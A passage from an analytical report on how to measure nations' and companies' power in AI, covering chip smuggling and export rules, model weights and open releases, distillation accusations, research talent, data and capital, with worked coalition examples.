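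Smuggling also makes sales records inaccurate, because a chip that Nvidia sold to a buyer in Singapore may be running in China. Singapore's government confirmed in November that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. If 100,000 H100s had reached Chinese companies this way, their holdings would have been about 10% higher than Epoch AI's estimate of a million. That error would hardly alter a comparison with Google's 5 million, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two Chinese companies.

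Several proposals would replace this guesswork with checks. US senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips so that it can tell when they go astray. Researchers have suggested a method that relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer arrives after t thousandths of a second, the chip is at most

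300 × t / 2 kilometres

away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 thousandths of a second is no more than 750 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A cheat can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further off, but cannot speed it up. The method works only if nobody can extract the secret key from the chip.

Such a location check would have caught diverted chips but not remote access, because a chip in Malaysia that works for a company in Hangzhou is where it is reported to be. The November rule relies on data centres and chip sellers to identify the user by investigating their own customers, including who owns those customers indirectly. They have the records, but they earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away, so the system depends on how much they fear the penalties.

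### Whether a state commands its companies' compute

Adding up companies' chips by nationality gives a figure for each state, as in Clancy and Naugle's model, where a nation's power in AI depends on all its hardware. The sum measures the state's power only if the state can direct what its companies do with their chips. The United States is predominant if it is credited with the chips of its five largest owners, but no actor is predominant if each company is counted separately. A modeller also can't list the United States and Google as separate actors and credit both with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, because R would include the same chips twice.

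The November rule is good evidence that the US government can block access to compute. It can keep Nvidia from selling chips to a data centre in Malaysia because of who the data centre's customers are, and it put the rule into force before the public could comment. But being able to stop a company from leasing chips to Alibaba doesn't mean the government can make it train a model for the army. For that, the government would have to rent the compute like any other customer or use emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to require companies to fill government orders first. How far the Act would reach into a company's research clusters is untested.

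So a government's power over its companies' compute may count towards its ability to block other countries' projects but not towards its ability to win. If the United States can keep 70% of the world's compute out of other countries' projects, those projects are limited to the remaining 30%, even if the US government could use little of the 70% itself. A single number for the United States would either overstate its ability to win or understate its ability to block.

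A government also has to act as one before it can command anyone else, and the history of the rule gives some reason to doubt that the US government did. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The week before, the Treasury secretary had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. Acemoglu and colleagues count a group as a single player once it has resolved its internal disputes, which evidently took the US government some time.

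Hosting countries have more immediate power. Malaysia's government could close a data centre on its territory tomorrow, whoever owns the chips. It has much less influence over which chips arrive next year, because they now need an American licence, and the exemption for American companies means that Washington in effect treats their data centres in Malaysia as its own. A modeller should probably credit Malaysia with some of the compute it hosts in a crisis that lasts weeks, but most of the credit belongs to the country that controls the supply if the competition lasts years.

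China's government has more control over how its companies use the compute they rent abroad than over whether they keep access to it. It has great influence over Alibaba, and could presumably tell it which models to train on chips in Malaysia. But it can't secure Alibaba's access to those chips if the data centre fails to get its licence and turns the company away.

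## Model weights

The chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia are useful only if it has a model to run on them. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that an algorithm adjusts a model's billions or trillions of weights during training until the model can predict text, and that these weights hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single large hard drive.

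Only one actor at a time can hold a tonne of steel or a province, but many actors can hold the same model weights. As with the copied program in the five-actor example, the total grows with every copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, contrasts model weights with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Workers could find that equipment, such as radios on masts, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

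### The best model or the sum

Suppose developer U has a model that scores 90 on a capability test, and developers V and W each have a model that scores 80. If scores can be added like chip counts, the total is 250 and a coalition needs more than 125 to win. V and W together have 160, so they beat U, and all three developers are essential.

But V and W do not have a model that scores 160. If they share their weights, each has a copy of both models and will use the better one for any given task. Their joint holding is still 80, and U beats them. Under this best-model rule, a coalition's power is the highest score among its members:

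power of a coalition = max(score of each member)

U now wins alone, so no minimal winning coalition includes V or W. U has 36% of the summed scores and is effectively predominant.

V also has nothing to trade for its safety, unlike the threatened actor E in the five-actor example. U already has a better model, so a copy of V's is worthless to it. U could raise V to 90 without lowering its own level, but it would then no longer be ahead.

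*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Amazon's Ergo scored 323, and anyone can download the weights of both. Their scores add up to 660, but downloading both doesn't give anyone a model that scores 660.

The best-model rule is a little too strict, because allies gain something if their models have different strengths. V's model might score 95 on coding and 65 on mathematics, and W's the reverse. Each averages 80, but if the allies send every task to the better model, they average 95 and beat U. More generally, if a second model adds a fraction g of its score to the first, V and W have 80 + 80g, which exceeds 90 once g is more than one-eighth. For Kimi and Ergo to match Claude Fable 5.2, g would have to be nearly one-tenth. Developers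 use similar data and training methods, so g is probably small, but the allies also have only a small gap to close.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot undo the release or choose who benefits. An open release therefore doesn't work as a concession to one particular attacker. It also gives every actor with enough hardware at least that model's capability. If V published its model, each of these actors would have at least 80 points, and U's private weights would give it an advantage of only 10 points.

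Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days before Raschka's comparison, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, counting an open model as caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. The gap was six months when the open model had to score strictly higher.

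Open models seem to lag further behind on tests that developers cannot study beforehand. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, estimates the lag at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that this is because developers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

Estimates of the gap in hacking skill are similar. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model when it ran its tests, trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

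How much a lag of a few months matters depends on what people can do with the older model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth.

### Paid access

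Developers of the leading closed models sell access to them without giving customers the weights. A customer sends a request over the internet, and the model runs on chips that the developer or a cloud company controls. The supplier can end this access, as it can end a lease of compute. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

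Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI began with a preview open only to users the US government had selected (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*).

A customer that loses access to a model loses only the difference in capability between that model and the next best one it can get. If U stops serving a customer, the customer can switch to V and drop from 90 to 80. If V's weights are open, the customer keeps 80 even when all three developers refuse to serve it. A coalition of sellers can therefore block access to the best models but not to capabilities that open models already have.

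Refusing customers also has drawbacks and does not always work. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Every extra identity check will turn away some honest customers, and a determined buyer can go through a reseller.

### Distillation

A developer with access to a stronger model can use distillation to reproduce part of what that model can do. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model, which has different weights, to produce similar ones.

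Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews the evidence on how much distillation helps. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while models that had learned from its answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion active parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. The essay's guess is that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy, and the savings vary enormously between tests. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, so in the three-developer example it could take V from 80 towards 90 but not, by itself, past U.

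In September 2026 the US government made its most detailed accusation of distillation, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, often through resellers that hide who is using the models, and that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development.

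The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and R1 came out at the beginning of 2025. But the list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. These two entries must either concern later versions of DeepSeek's models or be mistakes.

Anthropic has more specific evidence about MiniMax. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

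American companies have done more about distillation than their government has. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the three companies began sharing information about suspected attempts. The September advisory urged companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation far more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say that the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

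The US government has responded to distillation mostly with accusations and advice. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A bipartisan bill that month would have the government's standards institute write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

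There are early signs that the companies' measures against distillation work. Z.AI did not release its next flagship model in November as planned, and one person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen to nine months, from three to six, if distillation became impossible. But the American rule on remote access to chips took effect in November, so if Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to know which measure caused it.

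### Copies need chips

At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips before any of them did any work. An actor with 35 H100s can run one copy, which can serve many users at once, and an actor with 35,000 can run a thousand. If C is the number of chips an actor has and c is the number that one copy needs, then

running copies = C / c

Two actors with identical weights can differ in power as much as their chips do, however they got the weights. A thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes, but would need many chips to use it on a large scale.

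Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a developer draw on compute that other companies have built, which he called "an amplifying effect".

Moonshot's influence spreads when others run Kimi, but most of the chips are owned in the United States, China's rival. If the five largest American owners of compute and all Chinese companies ran Kimi on every chip they own, the American companies would run more than a dozen copies for each copy run by the Chinese companies.

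### How long a lead lasts

Weights never wear out, but they lose value as better models appear. Claude Fable 5 had the best score of any public model in June 2026. If Anthropic had stopped training then, anyone could have downloaded a model with a higher score by early November. An actor that stops buying chips also falls behind, but more gradually.

Keeping a model private doesn't stop others from matching its capabilities. In April 2026, one American developer judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, according to an American developer's assessment reported by the House committee, an open-weight model from Z.AI could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level, so the exclusive lead in this skill lasted about five months.

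Older weights can keep their value in contests where the opponent doesn't improve. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A stronger model may do this faster, but GLM-5.3 will remain good enough until software makers deliver fixes as soon as they publish them.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

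Anyone can test a public model, so its capability is easier to observe than a company's stock of chips. But Epoch AI notes that leading developers hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates may understate the gap between open and closed models. Its data include a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that is marked as unreleased and has no score.

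A developer's public score is therefore a minimum. Public tests will usually underestimate a company's best model, whereas estimates of its compute can be too high or too low. If V's public model scores 80 but V also has a private model that scores 95, V is the real leader, and U and W do not know it. The 93-day gap is a minimum for the same reason. If Anthropic used Claude Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, the real gap was about five months.

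Rivals also can't buy access to a private model or distil it. Its owner can use it for research, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the lead of developers with more compute in the next few years, even if their share of compute stays the same.

### A resource or a multiplier

Weights are neither conserved nor additive, so they make a poor rᵢ. They work better as a multiplier on compute:

power = q × C

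Here C is the actor's compute and q is how much useful work each unit of it does with the best weights the actor has. Suppose U has 100 chips, V and W have 60 each, and U's better model gets 1.5 times as much work out of a chip as theirs do:

| Who has U's weights | U | V | W | Half the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U alone | 150 | 60 | 60 | 135 | U is predominant |
| U and V | 150 | 90 | 60 | 150 | U can block but cannot win alone |
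| Everyone | 150 | 90 | 90 | 165 | Any two can win |

U's power is 150 in every row, but U loses its predominance by letting others copy its weights, and asking for the weights back would not restore it. Sharing weights, like sharing training methods, raises the allies' total power, here from 210 units to 240 for U and V.

These results depend on the value of q, which nobody has measured well. If U's model were less than 1.2 times as productive as the others, U would not be predominant even with exclusive weights. q also varies with the task. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine jobs and can cost up to 50 times less. For those jobs, the weaker model may well have the higher q. For a problem that only the best model can solve, a weaker model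 has a q of zero, no matter how many chips run it.

A multiplier is the wrong form for contests that a few running copies of a model can decide, such as finding one serious flaw in an enemy's software. Once an actor has enough compute to run those copies, more compute hardly matters, and the outcome depends on whether its model is good enough. A coalition could then block outsiders only by keeping every copy of every good enough model from them, which is already impossible for anything that open-weight models can do.

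## Talent, data and capital

An actor that wants a better model than any available for download has to train one, which takes researchers, data and money as well as chips. Researchers choose their own employers, several companies can hold the same data, and the usefulness of money depends on what it can buy. The balance-of-power model does not account for any of this.

### Where AI researchers work

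Counts of AI talent differ on which country leads. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from a Stanford University institute, has one of the fullest, but it covers only leading AI authors and inventors outside China, using a database compiled from their research, datasets and models. For 2025 it lists 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The United States has 42% of the people in the 21 countries listed, but that figure can't be used as its share of R because the total excludes China, its main rival.

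China leads in the counts that include it. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) reports that about 32% of papers at a leading AI conference came from the United States and over half from mainland China and Hong Kong together, which would make China predominant if papers were the power resource.

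American institutions nevertheless produced 50 of the notable AI models of 2025, and Chinese institutions 30. Chips probably explain part of the difference, and so does the use of paper counts to measure talent. A paper counts the same whether a student or a chief scientist wrote it, and the companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from author counts how many people at a company know how to carry out a very large training run.

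Adjusting headcounts for skill can also change countries' rankings considerably. When Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, weighted the populations of 144 countries by skill and national readiness to use AI, 89 countries moved at least ten places from their population rank.

### People who move

Where researchers begin their careers does not reliably predict whom they will later work for. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American universities or companies in 2019 and found that 87 still did, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Limited data also suggested to the Carnegie Endowment that more of China's talented researchers now stay in China from the start.

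Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, seem to have found the opposite. They traced the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers, and 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China. How long a researcher had spent in the United States did not predict whether they stayed there. But Johnston and Zegart started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, while the Carnegie Endowment started with people already in America. Neither sample shows how likely a typical Chinese researcher abroad is to go home.

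The net inflow of leading AI authors and inventors to the United States fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which reports it as a twelve-month average. If these are averages of monthly figures, even the 2022 inflow added less than 2% a year to the American total, so migration changes a country's stock of talent slowly.

A company's position can change much faster, because it may depend heavily on a few people. In late 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered leading researchers very large pay packages. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Epoch AI says researchers often move from developers with a lot of compute to developers with less. These examples don't establish the rate at which researchers move between companies.

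None of these moves is a transfer in the model's sense, because in the model the holder of a resource decides to hand it over. Suppose the units in the five-actor example are researchers. E needs to bring A from 120 to 150, so it asks 30 of its 40 people to join A. If 20 agree, five stay and five resign to join B, then A has 140, B has 55 and E has 15. E has lost most of its staff, and A can still gain 10 by attacking. Even if all 30 joined A, one more person resigning to join A would bring it to 151 and make it predominant.

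Talent isn't conserved either. When an engineer changes jobs, the old employer loses the engineer's labour but keeps the code, the notes and the colleagues who know the same methods. The new employer gains both the labour and the engineer's knowledge. Companies also hire people from outside the field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the total staff of leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which they can't all have achieved by hiring from one another.

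Whether a coalition's research talent is the sum of its members' talent depends on the work. If one brilliant idea decides a contest, a coalition may be only as good as its best member. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that a huge number of mediocre AI researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If the work is a long list of separate engineering jobs, headcount is a reasonable measure. Much research probably falls in between. In those cases, a group that has already trained a large model together is worth more than the same number of strangers, and a rival that hires one member gets little of that advantage.

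### Whether chips can replace researchers

If companies could easily use more chips in place of researchers, a modeller could largely ignore talent and count compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define a company's research effort as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

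Here K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the company. When σ is 0, only the scarcer input matters.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers close substitutes.

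But leading models also grew, so an experiment near the size of a leading model became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of such experiments it could run, σ was −0.10, not statistically different from zero. On this reading, adding researchers doesn't help without adding experiments.

The choice between these estimates decides who is stronger. Company F in the earlier example has 100 chips and 10 researchers, and company G has 20 chips and 50 researchers. With γ at one-half, and one chip and one researcher as equal units, their power is:

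| σ | F | G | Sum | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46 | 34 | 80 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 30 | 54 | 83 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

F is ahead when σ is above 1, and G is ahead when it is below 1. The middle row uses an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes. It is only a rough guide, because a researcher who is short of chips can plan smaller or better experiments, while a factory worker without a machine may have nothing to do.

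The data behind both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates are weak. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of released models. The level of the ratio hardly matters to the estimates, but a change in the ratio over time could make them badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

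σ may also change as methods improve. Researchers could learn to predict the behaviour of a large model from small experiments, make each experiment cheaper, or work on ideas that need no experiments at all. Each of these would make a shortage of chips less of an obstacle.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that developers publish the share of their research spending that goes to compute, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries once made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute were the other two-thirds, a 30% rise in chip prices would raise its share from 67% to 72% even if AI took over no more work. The measure therefore needs to be adjusted for prices.

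### AI with research judgement

Chips could replace researchers more directly if the models running on them did research well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on experimental taste, which is skill at designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The test used eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. At least two experts tried each problem, without AI help in designing their experiments.

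The model or expert under test only decided which experiments to run. One fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code in every attempt, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each model with the best expert attempt on the same problem:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed ÷ compute the model needed to reach the same score

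Claude Opus 5.5 typically matched the best expert's result with less than half the compute, a multiplier of 2.3. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, most of which was salary. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight problems, and its 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. That slower rate is the relevant one in a contest that rewards the best result rather than the one that used the least compute.

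The problems were also better defined than real research, because each came with a quick, reliable score and the models didn't have to choose which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the multipliers of two older Claude models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs so that they could ignore small gains, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions or in the experts' submissions.

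In July, METR (2026) collected estimates of a different effect, which is how much more work researchers get done with AI's help. Staff surveys put it at about twofold in one case and fourfold in another, and both reports urged great caution about these figures. Taste multiplies chips, while this kind of help multiplies researchers, so they benefit different companies. The table applies them to F and G under the strict rule that only the scarcer input counts:

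| What AI adds | F (100 chips, 10 researchers) | G (20 chips, 50 researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 |
| Four times as much work per researcher | 40 | 20 |
| 2.3 times as much from each chip | 10 | 46 |
| Both | 40 | 46 |

The 2.3 applies only if a company's own researchers are as good as Jaffe and Sherburn's best experts. A company with weaker researchers would gain more.

Companies can also run AI models as extra researchers, on chips they would otherwise use for experiments. If one chip could do the work of one researcher, F would do best to run 45 AI researchers and keep 55 chips for experiments, which would raise its power from 10 to 55. G can't turn people into chips, so it would stay at 20. F would overtake G if each AI researcher needed fewer than eight chips.

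Adding up the two companies' power would then better predict what they could do together. If each AI researcher uses one chip, F and G have a total power of 75 separately and 90 if they pool everything, a gain of a fifth. Without AI researchers, pooling doubles their total from 30 to 60. Compute that can substitute for talent is therefore closer to the additive resource the balance-of-power model assumes, and a company with many chips needs an ally with many researchers less.

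This holds only for the tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can perform, and better models shrink that human share. As long as some tasks require humans, F can't replace its missing people on them with more chips. Anyone who can buy Claude Opus 5.5 can buy its taste, but the seller can withdraw access, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

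### Data

Data has no common unit. Developers count text in tokens, but a token of careful scientific writing is worth more than a token of spam, and better text can make up for having much less of it. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers removed duplicates and poor text from its training data. Olmo has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4, but Stanford HAI's survey calls their results comparable on several tests. This overstates Olmo's performance on one of them, a mathematics contest on which an Olmo 3 model scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%, according to the survey's chart.

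The value of data also depends on who uses it. A hospital's X-rays are useful to a company training a model to detect tumours, and worth almost nothing to one training a model to write code, so a modeller can't give the hospital an rᵢ without saying which company it might join.

Allies' data adds up only if they hold different data:

data of V and W together = data of V + data of W − data they both hold

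Suppose three developers, V, W and X, have each collected the same 100 units of text from the web. V also has 10 units of private data, while W and X have 5 each. Counting all the data, V has 110 of 320 units, and any two developers can win together. Counting only private data, V has 10 of 20 units, exactly half, and is a veto player. The second count is better for a contest between these three, because the web text they all have gives none of them an advantage.

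Private data can be very valuable when nobody can collect or simulate a substitute. Drug companies hold years of laboratory results that never appeared on the web. Stanford HAI cites Bristol Myers Squibb among the firms that have turned to such data, and in October 2025 news reports said that Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda would pool data for AI drug discovery. Pooling makes sense because the companies hold largely different results. The agreement shows that they expect a benefit, but not how large it will be.

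Owners can also license data without giving it up, just as a developer can send someone a copy of its model weights and keep its own. The New York Times, for example, licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training in May 2025. A threatened actor could likewise offer an attacker a copy of its data. The copy adds to the total, so bringing the attacker to exactly half takes twice as many units as an ordinary transfer. An attacker with 140 of 300 units would need either a copy of 20, giving it 160 of 320, or a transfer of 10, giving it 150 of 300.

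In other cases a developer can make the data it needs. Models can write many of the problems and worked solutions that developers use in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Stanford HAI reports that such synthetic data improves models' reasoning and their handling of long texts. A company with enough compute doesn't need a rival's data for this purpose.

Synthetic data has not replaced human writing in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of human text. Epoch AI has projected that developers could run out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Ho and others, which argues that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the data they already have. If that continues,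 exclusive text will matter less than its scarcity suggests.

Outsiders can see very little of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training datasets for several of their largest models, and rivals can't tell from a finished model what its developer still has in reserve.

### Capital

Money comes closest to the resource in the balance-of-power model. Two companies with $10 billion each have $20 billion between them. Either can transfer any exact amount of its own money, and the recipient can spend it the same day. If the resource were money, E could pay A exactly 30 units.

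Money is also easier to observe than the other resources, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the biggest American technology companies' spending on AI data centres in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP, and expected almost $1 trillion worldwide. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

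Government investment in AI is harder to track than private investment. Private AI investment in the United States is about 23 times that in China, but The Next Web (2026) notes that this comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because the state invests through guidance funds that databases of private capital leave out. A coalition sum based on this ratio would imply far more certainty than the data support.

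A payment moves money without creating any, but an actor's total capital can grow without anyone else's shrinking. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Customers and investors can bring new money into the contest, so R may change a great deal within a few months.

### How fast money becomes compute

Capital is potential power until someone spends it, and over a few months the supply of chips is nearly fixed. If actor i spends mᵢ and sellers have S chips to sell at whatever price clears the market, then

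chips for actor i = S × mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Suppose A spends 60 and B spends 40 on a fixed supply of 100 chips. If B doubles its spending, it gets 57 chips, only 43% more than before. If A then doubles its spending too, both have their original number of chips at twice the price. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026 suggests that something like this has been happening, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely causes.

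Higher prices also favour actors that already own chips over actors that hold cash. If the price of compute rises by 30%, a company that had enough money for 120 units can afford only about 92. That moves it from ahead of a rival that owns 100 units to behind it.

Building new capacity takes longer still. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, and 22 in the United Arab Emirates before any delay from the war in Iran. In a contest that ends within a year, an actor with new money can mostly get only chips that are already in data centres, as Anthropic did when it rented SpaceX's, or chips for buildings that are nearly finished. The chip-rental company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it took weeks.

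Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost of delay by modelling a 100-megawatt data centre with a lifetime value of about $10 billion. In their model, opening a year late in the United States would cost the data centre $543 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would ($441 million). They stress that the result depends on contestable assumptions and mostly public data.

Opening a year late reduces the data centre's value by only about 5.5%, because it still earns most of its revenue later. The loss of power in a race is much larger. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a data centre that would have held 1% of world capacity on time would hold about 0.3% if it opened a year late with the same chips, a share about 70% smaller. Newer chips would recover some of that share, but the owner would still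 have gone a year without the data centre's capacity.

Money budgeted for compute can take a long time to produce any. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories". That month, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running an estimated 100,000 of them. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their report in June 2026, nobody had begun building a gigafactory. A modeller who counted the programme's budget as power would have credited Europe with compute that did not exist.

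Capital could also become the scarce resource. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Leading developers have been increasing their compute about fourfold a year, partly by taking a growing share of the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that once they can't raise that share further, keeping up the pace would require total spending to more than double every year, even as chips deliver more computing power for the same price.

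### Finding a seller

All of this assumes that someone will sell. Alibaba has plenty of money, but American chip rules limit what it can buy or rent. Researchers could refuse Zuckerberg's offers, and the New York Times could have refused Amazon's. Suppose three actors have 60, 50 and 40 units of capital, so that any two can beat the third. If every maker of leading chips refuses to deal with the richest, only the other two actors' 90 units can be spent on such chips, and the actor with 50 is predominant in any contest that depends on them.

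Capital can still give a buyer power when a supplier refuses to sell, because such refusals are rarely complete. A rich buyer can pay more, go through a reseller, buy more of a slower chip or, given many years, finance its own suppliers. Its 60 units are therefore worth between nothing and their full amount, depending on how many other companies could make the chips it needs and how long they would take.

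## Chip supply chains

Very few companies can make leading AI chips. A company that dominates one stage of production may own no AI compute and still be able to stop everyone else from getting more.

### From design to finished chip

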